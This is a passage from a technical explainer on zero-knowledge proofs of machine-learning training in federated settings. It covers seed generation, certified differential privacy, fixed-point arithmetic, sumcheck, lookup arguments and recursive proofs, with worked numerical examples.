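2. The auditor picks a random number *r* and sends it to the prover, with a signature on a hash of the commitment and *r*.
3. The prover combines the two bit by bit into the seed *s* = *k* ⊕ *r*, where a bit of *s* is 1 if the bits of *k* and *r* differ.

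If *k* is 1011 and *r* is 0110, the seed *s* is 1101. The prover fixed *k* before seeing *r*, so it could not control the seed, and the auditor cannot calculate *s* without *k*. The later proof of training shows, without revealing *k* or *s*, that the prover used this seed and that the auditor's signature is valid. The auditor should send only one *r* per run, because otherwise the prover could claim a crash, ask for another *r* and again choose among seeds.

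A federation with hundreds of rounds can shorten the procedure. Each client commits to *k* once, then computes each round's seed by hashing *k* with the round's tag and a public random number that nobody knew when the client committed. Only the client can calculate the seed, but the client cannot choose its value. Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tie the seed to its context, to stop clients from trying seeds until they get noise they like.

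### Proving differentially private training

Confidential-DPproof uses the joint seed to prove that a whole training run was differentially private. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the outcome. If $D$ and $D'$ are data sets that differ in one record, a training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private when, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

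$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.55, replacing one record can make any outcome at most 1.73 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ.

The standard way to achieve this is DP-SGD, a version of gradient descent that limits each record's influence and adds noise. For clinic B, the two patients' gradients for (*w*, *b*) are (−2, −2) and (−12, −4), whose lengths are about 2.8 and 12.6. If the limit is 5, the clinic keeps the shorter gradient unchanged and shrinks the longer one to (−4.7, −1.6). It then sums the two gradients, adds random noise to each component, divides by the batch size and takes its step. The noise follows a normal distribution whose spread is proportional to the limit, so that it can mask any one patient's contribution.

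Before training, the prover announces the ε and δ it intends to achieve, agrees the settings with the auditor and commits to its data. The two then generate the seed. For every step, the prover has to show that it took the batch from a shuffle determined by the seed, calculated and shortened each record's gradient, added the right noise and updated the model correctly. To obtain the noise, the proof turns two uniform random numbers $u_1$ and $u_2$ from the seed into normally distributed ones with the Box–Muller formula:

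$$z_1 = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\cos(2\pi u_2), \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{-2 \ln u_1}\,\sin(2\pi u_2)$$

If the proof holds, the auditor can calculate ε from the public settings with a standard formula, without ever seeing the data, the noise or the model.

The resulting ε is an upper limit on what the model leaks about the committed records. Auditors who attack a finished model can only find a lower limit, because a better attack may exist. Shamsabadi and colleagues cite an audit that found a lower limit of 1.6 where the theoretical limit was 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that tests of the finished model alone cannot verify any such guarantee. Its counterexample is a training algorithm with a backdoor that outputs the training data when triggered.

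Shamsabadi and colleagues ran the protocol between two Amazon cloud machines, with δ = 0.00001. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and MNIST contains images of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Test accuracy | Certified ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 0.18 | 4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 88% | 0.28 | 25 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 0.55 | 100 hours |
| MNIST | 98% | 0.74 | 100 hours |

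The accuracy is high because the proof covers only a small part of the model. For CIFAR-10, a network pretrained on public images turned each photograph into a list of features, and the private training only fitted a logistic regression to those features, in 225 steps. Proving the training of the whole network would have required too much computation.

One weakness of the certificate is that its formula for ε assumes the prover draws each batch independently, while the protocol shuffles the data once and cuts them into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues say they could switch to independent draws with negligible overhead. More seriously, the prover can tamper with the data before committing to them. If a hospital enters the same patient a hundred times, the limit on influence applies to each copy separately, so the patient can have up to a hundred times the permitted influence.

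The protocol's main drawback for a federation is that it convinces only the auditor who takes part. The commitments depend on a secret key that the auditor holds, and the two machines exchange large amounts of data throughout. Abdolmaleki and colleagues designed VeriDP to produce proofs that anyone can check at any time. Each client proves its own DP-SGD steps, and the proofs are 3 to 4 KB and take 2 to 5 milliseconds to check.

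## Turning one training step into a provable computation

Once the county hospital has registered its records and fixed its seed, it has to prove the middle equation of the relation, which requires the update to be the result of running the training specification on those records. Proof systems check additions and multiplications of whole numbers. Training also involves fractions, comparisons and exponentials, so the hospital has to rewrite each step as equations that a proof system can handle. Operations that take almost no time on an ordinary computer can account for most of those equations.

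### Finite fields and fixed-point numbers

Most proof systems calculate in a finite field, which works like a clock with a prime number of hours. The Schnorr example used remainders after division by 23, and the numbers from 0 to 22 form such a field. Because 23 is prime, every number except 0 has a reciprocal. The reciprocal of 2 is 12, since 2 × 12 = 24, which has a remainder of 1 when divided by 23.

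In equations, 12 therefore behaves like one half, but its neighbour 11 behaves like minus one half, so rounding to a nearby number doesn't give a close approximation. Proof systems instead use fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying every fraction by an agreed scale and rounding the result to a whole number. At a scale of 1000, 0.5 becomes 500 and −0.25 becomes −250. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the clock, as they did in secure aggregation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) mentions 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647, as a common choice of prime. In that field, −250 is 2,147,483,397.

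### A gradient step in whole numbers

Suppose a linear model has weights (0.5, −0.25), and the client trains it on one record with input (2, 1) and target 1. The loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, so the error is −0.25. Multiplying the error by the inputs gives the gradient, (−0.5, −0.25). The client multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, so the new weights are (0.55, −0.225).

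With every value multiplied by 1000, the weights are 500 and −250, the inputs are 2000 and 1000, the target is 1000, and the learning rate is 100. The product of two scaled numbers contains the factor of 1000 twice, so the client has to divide it by 1000 before using it again.

| Quantity | Calculation | Rescaled | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 500 × 2000 + (−250) × 1000 = 750,000 | 750 | 0.75 |
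| Error | 750 − 1000 = −250 | | −0.25 |
| First gradient | −250 × 2000 = −500,000 | −500 | −0.5 |
| Second gradient | −250 × 1000 = −250,000 | −250 | −0.25 |
| First change | 100 × (−500) = −50,000 | −50 | −0.05 |
| Second change | 100 × (−250) = −25,000 | −25 | −0.025 |
| First new weight | 500 − (−50) = 550 | | 0.55 |
| Second new weight | −250 − (−25) = −225 | | −0.225 |

The step takes six multiplications but only five rescalings, because the client adds the two products in the prediction before rescaling. In a large network, where each output is a sum of thousands of products, adding first means one rescaling per output instead of thousands.

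Skipping the rescalings would make the numbers outgrow the field. The scale would be a million after one multiplication, a billion after two and a trillion after three, but the field has only 2.1 billion elements. *Bionetta* (2025) notes that an earlier conversion tool, keras2circom, left such overflows in deep networks unresolved.

### Remainders and range checks

All five divisions in the example come out even, which rarely happens in practice. If the error were −0.033 and an input 0.25, the product would be −33 × 250 = −8250. Rounding down gives −9, with a remainder:

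$$-8250 = 1000 \times (-9) + 750$$

The proof system cannot divide and round, but it can check this equation. The client computes the quotient and remainder itself and adds both to the witness. The equation alone does not prevent cheating, because a client could replace a gradient of −0.009 with 0.5 by claiming a quotient of 500 and a remainder of −508,250, which also satisfy the equation. The proof must therefore also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 999.

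The quotient needs a limit too, because field arithmetic wraps around. In the field with 2,147,483,647 elements, the equation for dividing −8250 by 1000 also holds with a quotient of 36,507,213 and a remainder of 749, because 36,507,213 × 1000 + 749 differs from −8250 by 17 times the prime. Limiting the quotient to between about −1 million and 1 million rules this out.

These limits are harder to check than the multiplications. A finite field has no order, since going far enough up from any number leads back to it, so no equation can directly state that one number is smaller than another. The usual solution is to write the number in binary. The client supplies ten values $b_0, \dots, b_9$ for the remainder and proves that

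$$b_i(1-b_i) = 0 \text{ for each } i, \qquad b_0 + 2b_1 + 4b_2 + \dots + 512\,b_9 = 750$$

The equations on the left force each value to be 0 or 1, and the other equation forces the remainder to be between 0 and 1023. To exclude 1000 to 1023, the client applies the same check to 999 minus the remainder. This extra check is unnecessary if the scale is a power of two, such as 1024, which is one reason most systems use powers of two.

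*Spain* (DeStefano, Golub and colleagues, 2026) counts *k* + 1 constraints for a range check on a *k*-bit number. Each constraint requires the product of two sums to equal a third sum. By that count, each rescaling in the example takes 45 constraints: one for the division, 22 for the remainder and 22 for a 21-bit quotient. The five rescalings take 225 constraints, and the six multiplications take six.

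At this rate, a linear model with a million weights would need about 93 million constraints for one step on one record. DeStefano and colleagues put the practical limit for a single machine at about 2<sup>29</sup> (537 million) constraints, unless it has terabytes of memory and hundreds of cores. A machine with that limit could prove about five steps at a time.

### A step of a neural network

A neural network applies the same kind of calculation in layers. Let $A_{\ell-1}$ be the matrix that enters layer $\ell$, with one row per record in the batch, and $W_\ell$ the layer's weights. A training step then has four parts:

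1. In the forward pass, each layer computes $Z_\ell = A_{\ell-1}W_\ell$ and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, to get $A_\ell$.
2. At the loss, the client calculates how the loss changes with the network's output. For half the squared error, this is the prediction minus the target. The loss itself need not appear in the proof, because the update does not depend on it.
3. In the backward pass, the client works back through the layers. If $G_\ell$ is the gradient for $Z_\ell$, the gradient for the weights is $A_{\ell-1}^{\top}G_\ell$, and the layer passes $G_\ell W_\ell^{\top}$ back to the one before it. ReLU blocks the gradient wherever it blocked the signal.
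4. The optimizer update changes the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, as in the worked example.

Each layer needs three large matrix products, except the first, which needs only two because it has no earlier layer to pass a gradient to. These products make up nearly all the arithmetic in ordinary training.

Optimizers such as Adam add harder operations. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The proof therefore has to cover a square root and a division for every weight, and the witness also includes the averages because they carry over to the next step.

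### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes about a billion multiplications. If each multiplication needed its own constraint, a single matrix product would require more constraints than one machine can handle. The sumcheck protocol avoids this by checking the whole product at a random point.

Suppose a client has committed to three matrices and claims that *XY* = *Z*:

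$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Z = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. A straight line through rows 0 and 1 extends the matrix to any other row: row *t* is (1 − *t*) times row 0 plus *t* times row 1. The same works for columns. Cryptographers call the result the multilinear extension of the matrix. The protocol then runs as follows, with numbers small enough not to wrap around:

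1. The verifier picks a random row and column, say row 2 and column 3. Row 2 of *Z* is −(19, 22) + 2(43, 50) = (67, 78), and extending that to column 3 gives −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100. The client claims this value.
2. Row 2 of *X* is (5, 6), and column 3 of *Y* is (8, 10). If *Z* is the product of *X* and *Y*, then 100 must equal 5 × 8 + 6 × 10, as it does.
3. The client extends these two lists as well, to 5 + *t* and 8 + 2*t*, and sends their product, *g*(*t*) = 40 + 18*t* + 2*t*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
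4. The verifier picks a random *t*, say 4, and calculates *g*(4) = 144. The client opens one value from each commitment, 9 for *X* at row 2 and column 4, and 16 for *Y* at row 4 and column 3. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

Suppose the client changes the 50 in *Z* to 51. The value at row 2 and column 3 becomes 106, so the client needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. The true *g* doesn't meet this condition, so the client has to send a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18*t* + 2*t*². At *t* = 4 this gives 147, and the check fails. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so if the verifier picks *t* from two billion values, the client has almost no chance of passing the check.

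For matrices of size 1,024, the client repeats steps 3 and 4 ten times, halving the length of the lists each time and sending three numbers per round. Once the row and column are chosen, the client only has to combine the entries of each matrix into a list and work with the lists, so it never has to prove the billion multiplications one by one. *Modular Sumcheck Proofs with Applications to Machine Learning and Image Processing* (Balbás, Fiore and colleagues, 2023) credits Justin Thaler with this use of sumcheck. It also describes how to chain the protocol through a network by turning a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, which is the output of the layer before.

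The opened values and the polynomials would reveal information about the matrices. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) points to versions of sumcheck that prevent this with negligible overhead.

### ReLU and its gradient

ReLU breaks this chain because its output depends on whether a number is negative, and checking that in a finite field again requires writing the number in binary. Early work on provable training replaced ReLU with squares or other polynomials, which are easy to prove but change the network.

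Sun and colleagues keep the exact function. Their method, zkReLU, relies on the fact that the client has to rescale $Z_\ell$ anyway, and the bits for the rescaling also contain the sign. Take a scale of 4 and the value −21 before rescaling. In six bits it is 101011, where the first bit counts for −32 and the others for 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the total is −32 + 8 + 2 + 1. The client can read three things from these bits:

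- The first bit, 1, shows that the number is negative.
- The first four bits on their own are worth −8 + 2 = −6, and the next bit, 1, rounds this up to a quotient of −5.
- The last two bits give the remainder, −2 + 1 = −1. As required, 4 × (−5) − 1 = −21.

If *s* is the sign bit and *q* the quotient, the output of ReLU is (1 − *s*) × *q*, which is 0 here. In the backward pass, the client multiplies the rescaled incoming gradient by the same 1 − *s*. ReLU therefore adds little work beyond the rescaling, and the backward pass cannot use a different sign from the forward pass. The client commits to the values before and after every ReLU, so it can prove the layers in any order or all together. zkDL uses this to prove a training step of a ten-million-parameter network in under a second.

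### Softmax and lookup tables

Networks that choose between classes usually end with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, become 0.73 and 0.27. Language models also use softmax throughout the network. Binary digits don't help much with exponentials, and simple polynomials are accurate only over a narrow range. DeStefano and colleagues calculate that the standard degree-4 polynomial for *e*<sup>*x*</sup> is within 0.01 of the true value only when *x* is between −1.07 and 1.

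A lookup table avoids the calculation. The federation publishes a table of inputs and outputs, and the client proves that each pair it used is in the table. The general tool for this is a lookup argument, which *Certified but Private* (2026) describes as a proof that every entry of a committed list appears in a public table. Lookup arguments also work for range checks. With a table of the numbers from 0 to 999, the client can replace the 22 constraints on a remainder with one lookup.

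One common kind of lookup argument counts how often the client uses each entry. If it looks up 750, 249 and 750 again, then for every *X* where the fractions exist,

$$\frac{1}{X-750} + \frac{1}{X-249} + \frac{1}{X-750} = \frac{2}{X-750} + \frac{1}{X-249}$$

The left side has a term for each lookup, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by its count. The client commits to the lookups and the counts, and the verifier tests the equation at a random *X*. A false remainder such as −508,250 would add a fraction to the left side with no matching term on the right.

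The proving work grows with the number of lookups plus the size of the table. When Yoon and colleagues proved runs of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, tables with 2<sup>16</sup> entries accounted for 1.3 of about 103 seconds. With 2<sup>24</sup> entries, the total rose to 266 seconds. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses tables for the reciprocal square roots in the optimizer and keeps them small by linear interpolation between entries.

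For logistic regression, Garg and colleagues instead use two kinds of proof. For rescaling and other awkward operations, the prover simulates several parties who compute jointly on random shares of its data. It commits to what each party would have seen, and the verifier inspects a random few. Dropping digits takes little computation here, because the parties can reveal a number with a random mask added and remove the digits from that. A succinct proof covers the additions and multiplications that each party does alone. The proofs are much longer than those of an ordinary SNARK, but the prover does far less computation.

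### What rounding does to accuracy

A proof is of little use if the fixed-point model is much worse than the original, but for some kinds of model the loss of accuracy is small. *ZKBoost* (2026) used fixed-point arithmetic to train XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and stayed within 1% of standard XGBoost's accuracy.

Reducing numerical precision harms some parts of a neural network more than others. Yoon and colleagues measured its effect on the perplexity of nine language models, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Storing the weights in 8 bits raised perplexity by at most about a fifth. Using 8 bits for the activations, the values that pass between layers, made perplexity more than ten times as high for most models, and most needed 12 or 14 bits to come close to their original perplexity.

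Lookup tables reduced model quality more. With 16-bit tables, the perplexity of one 7-billion-parameter model rose about 1,500-fold. The cause was the table for the reciprocal square root, a function the model uses to keep activations at a steady size. In one place the function's inputs ranged from 0 to 65,461, so the table could only represent inputs almost exactly 1 apart, and two thirds of the inputs rounded to 0. Using a 24-bit table for this function alone restored the original quality.

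A single number format for the whole network is therefore a poor choice. *NanoZK* (2026) gives ordinary activations 15 binary places and a range of −1 to 1, but gives the inputs to softmax 11 places and a range of −8 to 8. Cutting precision to save proving time also makes little sense, since Yoon and colleagues found that using fewer than 16 bits for weights and activations hardly sped up the proof. Proving time jumps only when the numbers no longer fit in the field and each value needs several field elements.

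These measurements come from running finished models. Training adds a difficulty because its updates are so small. At a scale of 1000, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 0.004 are stored as 100 and 4. Their product is 400, and dividing by 1000 to restore the scale gives 0.4, which rounds down to 0, so the weight does not move. A gradient of −0.004 gives −0.4, which rounds down to −1, so the weight rises by 0.001, 2.5 times as much as it should. Over thousands of steps, rounding down would push every weight upwards. Rounding to the nearest whole number removes the drift but loses both updates. The specification therefore has to fix the rounding rule, and the scale has to be fine enough for the smallest updates that matter.

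### Floating point on real hardware

Most neural networks train on graphics processors (GPUs), which use floating-point numbers. These numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits and let the decimal point move. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010, so the result depends on the order of the additions. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPU programmers usually cannot control this order, so the same program can give different results when run twice on the same machine.

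If the county hospital trains in the usual floating-point arithmetic on a GPU, its new weights will almost certainly differ in the last digits from the fixed-point result, and the proof will fail. A verifier that re-runs the training can tolerate such small differences, but the equations in an ordinary proof must hold exactly. The hospital therefore has to train in fixed point and submit that result. The proof covers only this computation, not a floating-point run with the same settings. Fixed-point results are at least reproducible, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order.

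Fixed-point training is also slower, before the proof begins. Garg and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 262,144 records in about 1 second with ordinary floating point, but the same training took 11.5 seconds in the 128-bit field that their proof requires.

The hospital could instead prove the floating-point operations themselves, if it recorded the order in which they ran. The proof would have to account for the exponent and rounding of every operation. Yoon and colleagues compared proving times for the matrix products in one block of a 14-billion-parameter language model, processing a single word fragment. They measured 95 seconds for whole numbers and estimated 33.9 hours for floating point, almost 1,300 times as long. That ratio is approximate because they proved only eight columns of each floating-point product and extrapolated the rest.

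### Proofs for approximate arithmetic

Several researchers have therefore started to build proof systems that tolerate small errors. DeStefano and colleagues replace each exact constraint with one that has to hold only to within a small ε. This makes many operations far cheaper. To prove that *z* = *x*/*y*, the client shows that *y* × *z* is close to *x*, and needs no remainder or range check. To prove that *x* is at least *y*, it supplies a number *t* whose square is close to *x* − *y*, since no ordinary number has a negative square. ReLU takes three constraints, where *z* is the output for input *x*:

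$$s^2 \approx z - x, \qquad t^2 \approx z, \qquad (z-x)\,z \approx 0$$

The constraints with squares require *z* to be at least *x* and at least 0, and the last constraint requires *z* to equal either *x* or 0.

This would not work in a finite field, where squares can be negative: on the 23-hour clock, 8² = 64 leaves 18, which stands for −5. In Spain, the prover therefore commits to ordinary fractions first. The verifier then chooses a large random prime, and the two run sumcheck in that field to show that the squared errors of all the constraints add up to at most ε², so no single error can exceed ε. An honest prover has to be more accurate than this to keep the sum of its squared errors within ε². With a million constraints, it must keep each error below a thousandth of ε.

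Spain is a working system with a back-end of about 12,000 lines of code, and DeStefano and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, fluid simulations and other numerical programs. But they did not aim for zero knowledge, so a hospital could not use it to hide its records. Spain also limits the error of each operation rather than the error of the final result, and a dishonest client could push all the small errors in the same direction. A federation would have to calculate how far those errors could move an update.

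Spain still checks in exact arithmetic, whereas Bitan and colleagues make sumcheck itself approximate so that both parties can use floating point. Their protocol proves that a sum is close to a claimed value, and the verifier accepts each round if the two sides of its check agree to within a tolerance δ. A cheating prover can therefore try to shrink its error over several rounds. In the matrix example, the client that claimed 106 instead of 100 could add 6*t* to the true polynomial. If the verifier draws *t* between 0 and 1, the error has a one in a hundred chance of shrinking from 6 to less than 0.06, and the client can try again in the next round. A prover cannot make this kind of gradual progress in a finite field, because the check there is exact and a smaller error is no closer to passing.

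Bitan and colleagues show that such luck rarely lasts. If the claim is wrong by more than Δ, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most roughly

$$\frac{vd}{|S|} + 2^v\left(\frac{(v+1)\,\delta}{\Delta}\right)^{1/c_d}$$

where *v* is the number of rounds, *d* the degree of the polynomial in each variable, |*S*| the number of possible challenges, and $c_d$ about 2*d* when the challenges are complex numbers. To make the second term small, the verifier's tolerance has to be far tighter than the error it wants to detect. For a sum of 2<sup>30</sup> products, the protocol needs 111 extra bits of precision to catch a cheat half the time, and 227 to miss one less than once in a billion. An ordinary double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so software would have to combine several of them to hold each value. Bitan and colleagues have not implemented the protocol. They apply it to one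 simple task, checking the inner product of two data sets held on separate servers, for instance at two hospitals, and leave whole circuits to later work.

*Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) supplied that extension. Its protocol covers any computation built from layers of additions and multiplications of complex numbers. The verifier always accepts an honest prover whose result is within Δ<sub>0</sub> of the exact answer, and almost always rejects a result that is off by more than a larger amount, Δ. If the error is between the two, the verifier may accept or reject. Because error is measured against the exact answer, the proof does not depend on a particular rounding rule or order of operations, which would suit a client with a GPU.

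The main difficulty was keeping errors under control from layer to layer. The usual way of chaining sumcheck through a circuit moves to points where the error bounds no longer hold, so Das and colleagues label the parts of the circuit with complex numbers on the unit circle and choose every challenge from that circle too. The precision they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, which is large in training because each step adds a forward and a backward pass.

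Das and colleagues also give a zero-knowledge version, which Spain lacks. However, the proofs in this version are at least about as long as the witness, which for a hospital includes all the records it trained on. ReLU would need separate treatment because it is neither an addition nor a multiplication. The work is theoretical, with no reported implementation, so for now a hospital that wants to prove its training without revealing its data has to train in fixed point.

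## Proving many training steps in one short proof

A client usually trains for more than one step in a round. If the county hospital registers 10,000 records and trains on batches of 64, one pass over the data takes 157 steps. The hospital has to prove each step, and also that each step started from the weights the previous one produced.

Clinic B trains on one patient at a time, in two steps. Starting from the shared model (1, 0), the patient who stayed 2 days moves the weights to (1.2, 0.2), and the patient who stayed 5 days then moves them to (1.92, 0.44). The server should not see the intermediate weights (1.2, 0.2). But unless the proof requires the second step to start from those weights, the clinic can prove an honest first step and then start the second from any weights it likes.

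### Separate proofs joined by commitments

The simplest solution is for the clinic to commit to the weights after the first step. Call this commitment $c_1$. The clinic then proves two statements:

1. The weights in $c_1$ result from training on the first patient, starting from (1, 0).
2. The weights in $c_U$, the commitment to the update, result from training on the second patient, starting from the weights in $c_1$.

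The server checks that both proofs are valid and refer to the same $c_1$. Since the clinic cannot open $c_1$ to two different sets of weights, the second step must start from the weights the first one produced. The commitment has to cover everything one step passes to the next, including the running averages for the Adam optimizer. Each proof also needs a step number so that the clinic cannot use the same batch twice.

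A client that proves each training step separately needs only enough memory for one step. After training, it knows all the intermediate weights, so it can prove different steps on different machines at once. But the server has to receive and check a proof for every step. If each proof is 1 MB and takes a second to check, a run of 1,000 steps produces 1 GB of proofs and about 17 minutes of checking, for one client in one round.

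### One large circuit

Alternatively, the client can write the whole run as a single system of equations and prove it with an ordinary SNARK. The intermediate weights are then part of the witness, and the server gets one short proof. However, most SNARKs require the prover to hold every intermediate value of the computation in memory. A linear model with a million weights reaches the practical limit of a single machine after about five training steps, each on one record. Garg and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model this way, which ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

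Their own protocol, published in 2023, proves the training of a logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. It avoids the memory problem with MPC-in-the-head, the simulated joint computation described in the previous section. With three parties and the hundred-hour clock from secure aggregation, the prover could split the number 8 into shares of 5, 12 and 91. Any two of these shares reveal nothing about the 8, so the verifier can inspect two parties without learning it. A prover that falsifies the result must leave a mistake in some party's calculations or a mismatch between two parties, and it cannot know which parties the verifier will pick. With enough parties or repetitions, the chance of escaping detection is negligible.

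The prover can work through the training run piece by piece, reading data from disk as needed, but with the plain technique the proof is as long as the computation. Garg and colleagues shorten it by adding succinct proofs for each party's own arithmetic, so its length grows with the number of records but not the number of features.

The protocol has three phases:

| Phase | Depends on | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
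|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Neither data nor model | Not measured | Not measured | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | Data only | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online | Data and model | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

The whole proof is under 350 MB, less than a tenth of the size of the 4 GB data set. The two measured proving phases together took about 4,200 times as long as ordinary training, which took about 1 second, and about 370 times as long as the same training in the proof's finite field, which took 11.5 seconds.

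For a hospital in a federation, the split into phases matters more than the total time. The same data checks can be used for more than one model, so a hospital that keeps the same registered records could probably do them once and then spend about nine minutes per round on the online phase, though it would probably also need fresh material from the offline phase each round. Logistic regression is a simple model, but Garg and colleagues point out that it is useful on top of a large pretrained network, which is how Confidential-DPproof used it. Proofs for whole neural networks soon followed.

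### Stacking the steps

Sun and colleagues designed zkDL to prove many training steps of a neural network together. Every step repeats the same operations on different numbers, so the client stacks the corresponding matrices from all layers and steps, commits to each stack, and runs one sumcheck over the whole stack.

Suppose each step contains one multiplication: 2 × 3 = 6 in step 0 and 4 × 5 = 20 in step 1. The client commits to the stacks *x* = (2, 4), *y* = (3, 5) and *z* = (6, 20). As in the matrix example, a straight line through its values at positions 0 and 1 extends each stack to other positions.

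1. The verifier picks a random position, say 3. The client claims the value of *z* there, which is −2 × 6 + 3 × 20 = 48.
2. If both multiplications are right, 48 must equal −2 × (2 × 3) + 3 × (4 × 5). The client sends a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 are these two terms, −12 and 60:

$$g(s) = (5s-2)(2+2s)(3+2s) = 20s^3 + 42s^2 + 10s - 12$$

3. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 48. It then picks a random *s*, say 2, and calculates *g*(2) = 336.
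4. The client opens *x* and *y* at position 2, which gives 6 and 7. The verifier calculates the remaining factor itself, 5 × 2 − 2 = 8, and checks that 8 × 6 × 7 = 336.

If the client changes the 20 to 21, its claim in the first step becomes 51, and it needs a different cubic polynomial to match. As in the matrix example, a random *s* from a large field almost certainly exposes the change.

With 1,024 multiplications, the client needs ten such rounds and still opens each stack only once. In a real network, the entries are matrices rather than single numbers, so a check of an ordinary matrix product follows these rounds. To link each training step to the next, the client must also prove that the old weights minus the scaled gradient equal the weights in the next position.

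Training steps have to run in order, but zkDL's commitments to the values around every ReLU let the client prove all the steps together, as it does the layers. This makes the proof shorter. zkDL uses a commitment method called Hyrax, whose commitments grow with the square root of the data size, so a commitment to 100 steps is only about 10 times as large as a commitment to one. The sumcheck part of the proof grows even more slowly.

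But the client has to commit to the stacks before it knows the verifier's challenges, so it cannot finish the proof until training is over. It must also store or recompute the values from every step in the stack. For a long run, it would probably divide the steps into groups and link the groups with commitments.

Sun and colleagues measured their time of under a second per step on an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs in batches of 64. Other publications give different figures because zkDL changed between versions. The first version's abstract, which the International Association for Cryptologic Research carried in its *News item* (2023), reports less than a minute and less than 20 KB per step for a 16-layer network with 200 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives tens of seconds for 10 million parameters.

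### Proofs that check earlier proofs

A recursive proof also certifies an earlier proof, so the server only has to check the last one. Clinic B first proves the step from (1, 0) to the weights in $c_1$. Its second proof shows that the weights in $c_U$ follow from those in $c_1$ and that a valid proof exists for $c_1$. To show that the earlier proof is valid, the clinic writes the verifier's checking procedure as equations and includes the first proof in the witness. A third proof would check the second in the same way. The final proof is the same size however many steps there are.

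The checking procedure may be fast on an ordinary computer but require many equations to express, because it includes hashes, finite-field arithmetic and the opening of commitments. If these equations outnumber those for the training step, the client spends most of its time proving that it checked its earlier work.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reduces this overhead with a system called Kaizen. Kaizen uses sumcheck to prove each gradient step, because the proving work stays close to that of the computation, and then composes the proofs recursively. It also aggregates polynomial commitments so that it doesn't have to check each opening separately.

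Aggregation lets a client prove several claims with one opening. Suppose a client claims that two committed polynomials have the values 7 and 4 at the same point. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 10. With a suitable commitment method, it can combine the two commitments into a commitment to the first polynomial plus 10 times the second. The client opens only this combination, which should give 7 + 10 × 4 = 47. If the true values are 8 and 4, the opening gives 48, and the verifier detects the false claim. Two false values would pass only if their errors happened to cancel, which the client cannot arrange before it knows the multiplier.

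After every step, Kaizen's prover commits to the current model and produces a proof of all the training so far. The federation does not have to fix the number of steps in advance, so a client can stop early if the specification allows it. The client can also start proving during training, although it has to finish each proof before starting the next.

The 2024 preprint reports results for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, trained on batches of 16 images. Proving each step took 22 minutes, which was 43 times faster than generic recursion and used at most 1/224 of the memory. The final proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

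The paper later appeared at the 2024 ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes about 15 minutes per step for the same network, so the published system was probably faster than the one in the preprint. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a long run is impractical. One pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16 is 3,125 steps, which would take about 33 days to prove, or 48 days at the preprint's speed.

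The four ways of linking steps involve different trade-offs:

| Method | What the prover must handle at once | Growth of the proof with more steps | When proving can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate proofs | One step | In proportion | After the first step |
| One large circuit | All steps | Little or none | After the last step |
| Stacking | Values from all stacked steps | Slower than in proportion | After the last stacked step |
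| Recursion | One step and the check of an earlier proof | None | After the first step |

A client can combine these methods. For instance, it could stack 50 steps at a time and use recursion to join the stacks, so it would need only one recursive check for every 50 steps.

### Why zkDL looks so much faster than Kaizen

zkDL's time of under a second and Kaizen's 15 to 22 minutes differ by a factor of about a thousand for networks with the same number of parameters. The gap per image is even larger, because zkDL's batches have four times as many images. This does not mean that one proof method is thousands of times better than the other.

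Part of the difference is hardware. Kaizen's prover ran on ordinary processors, whereas Sun and colleagues wrote zkDL for graphics processors, which apply the same operation to thousands of numbers at once and so suit a proof built from stacked matrices.

The number of parameters is also a poor measure of the work in a step. A convolutional network such as VGG-11 applies each filter at many positions in an image, so it uses each filter's weights many times per image, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once. Two networks with 10 million parameters can therefore need very different numbers of multiplications, and the proof has to account for every multiplication.

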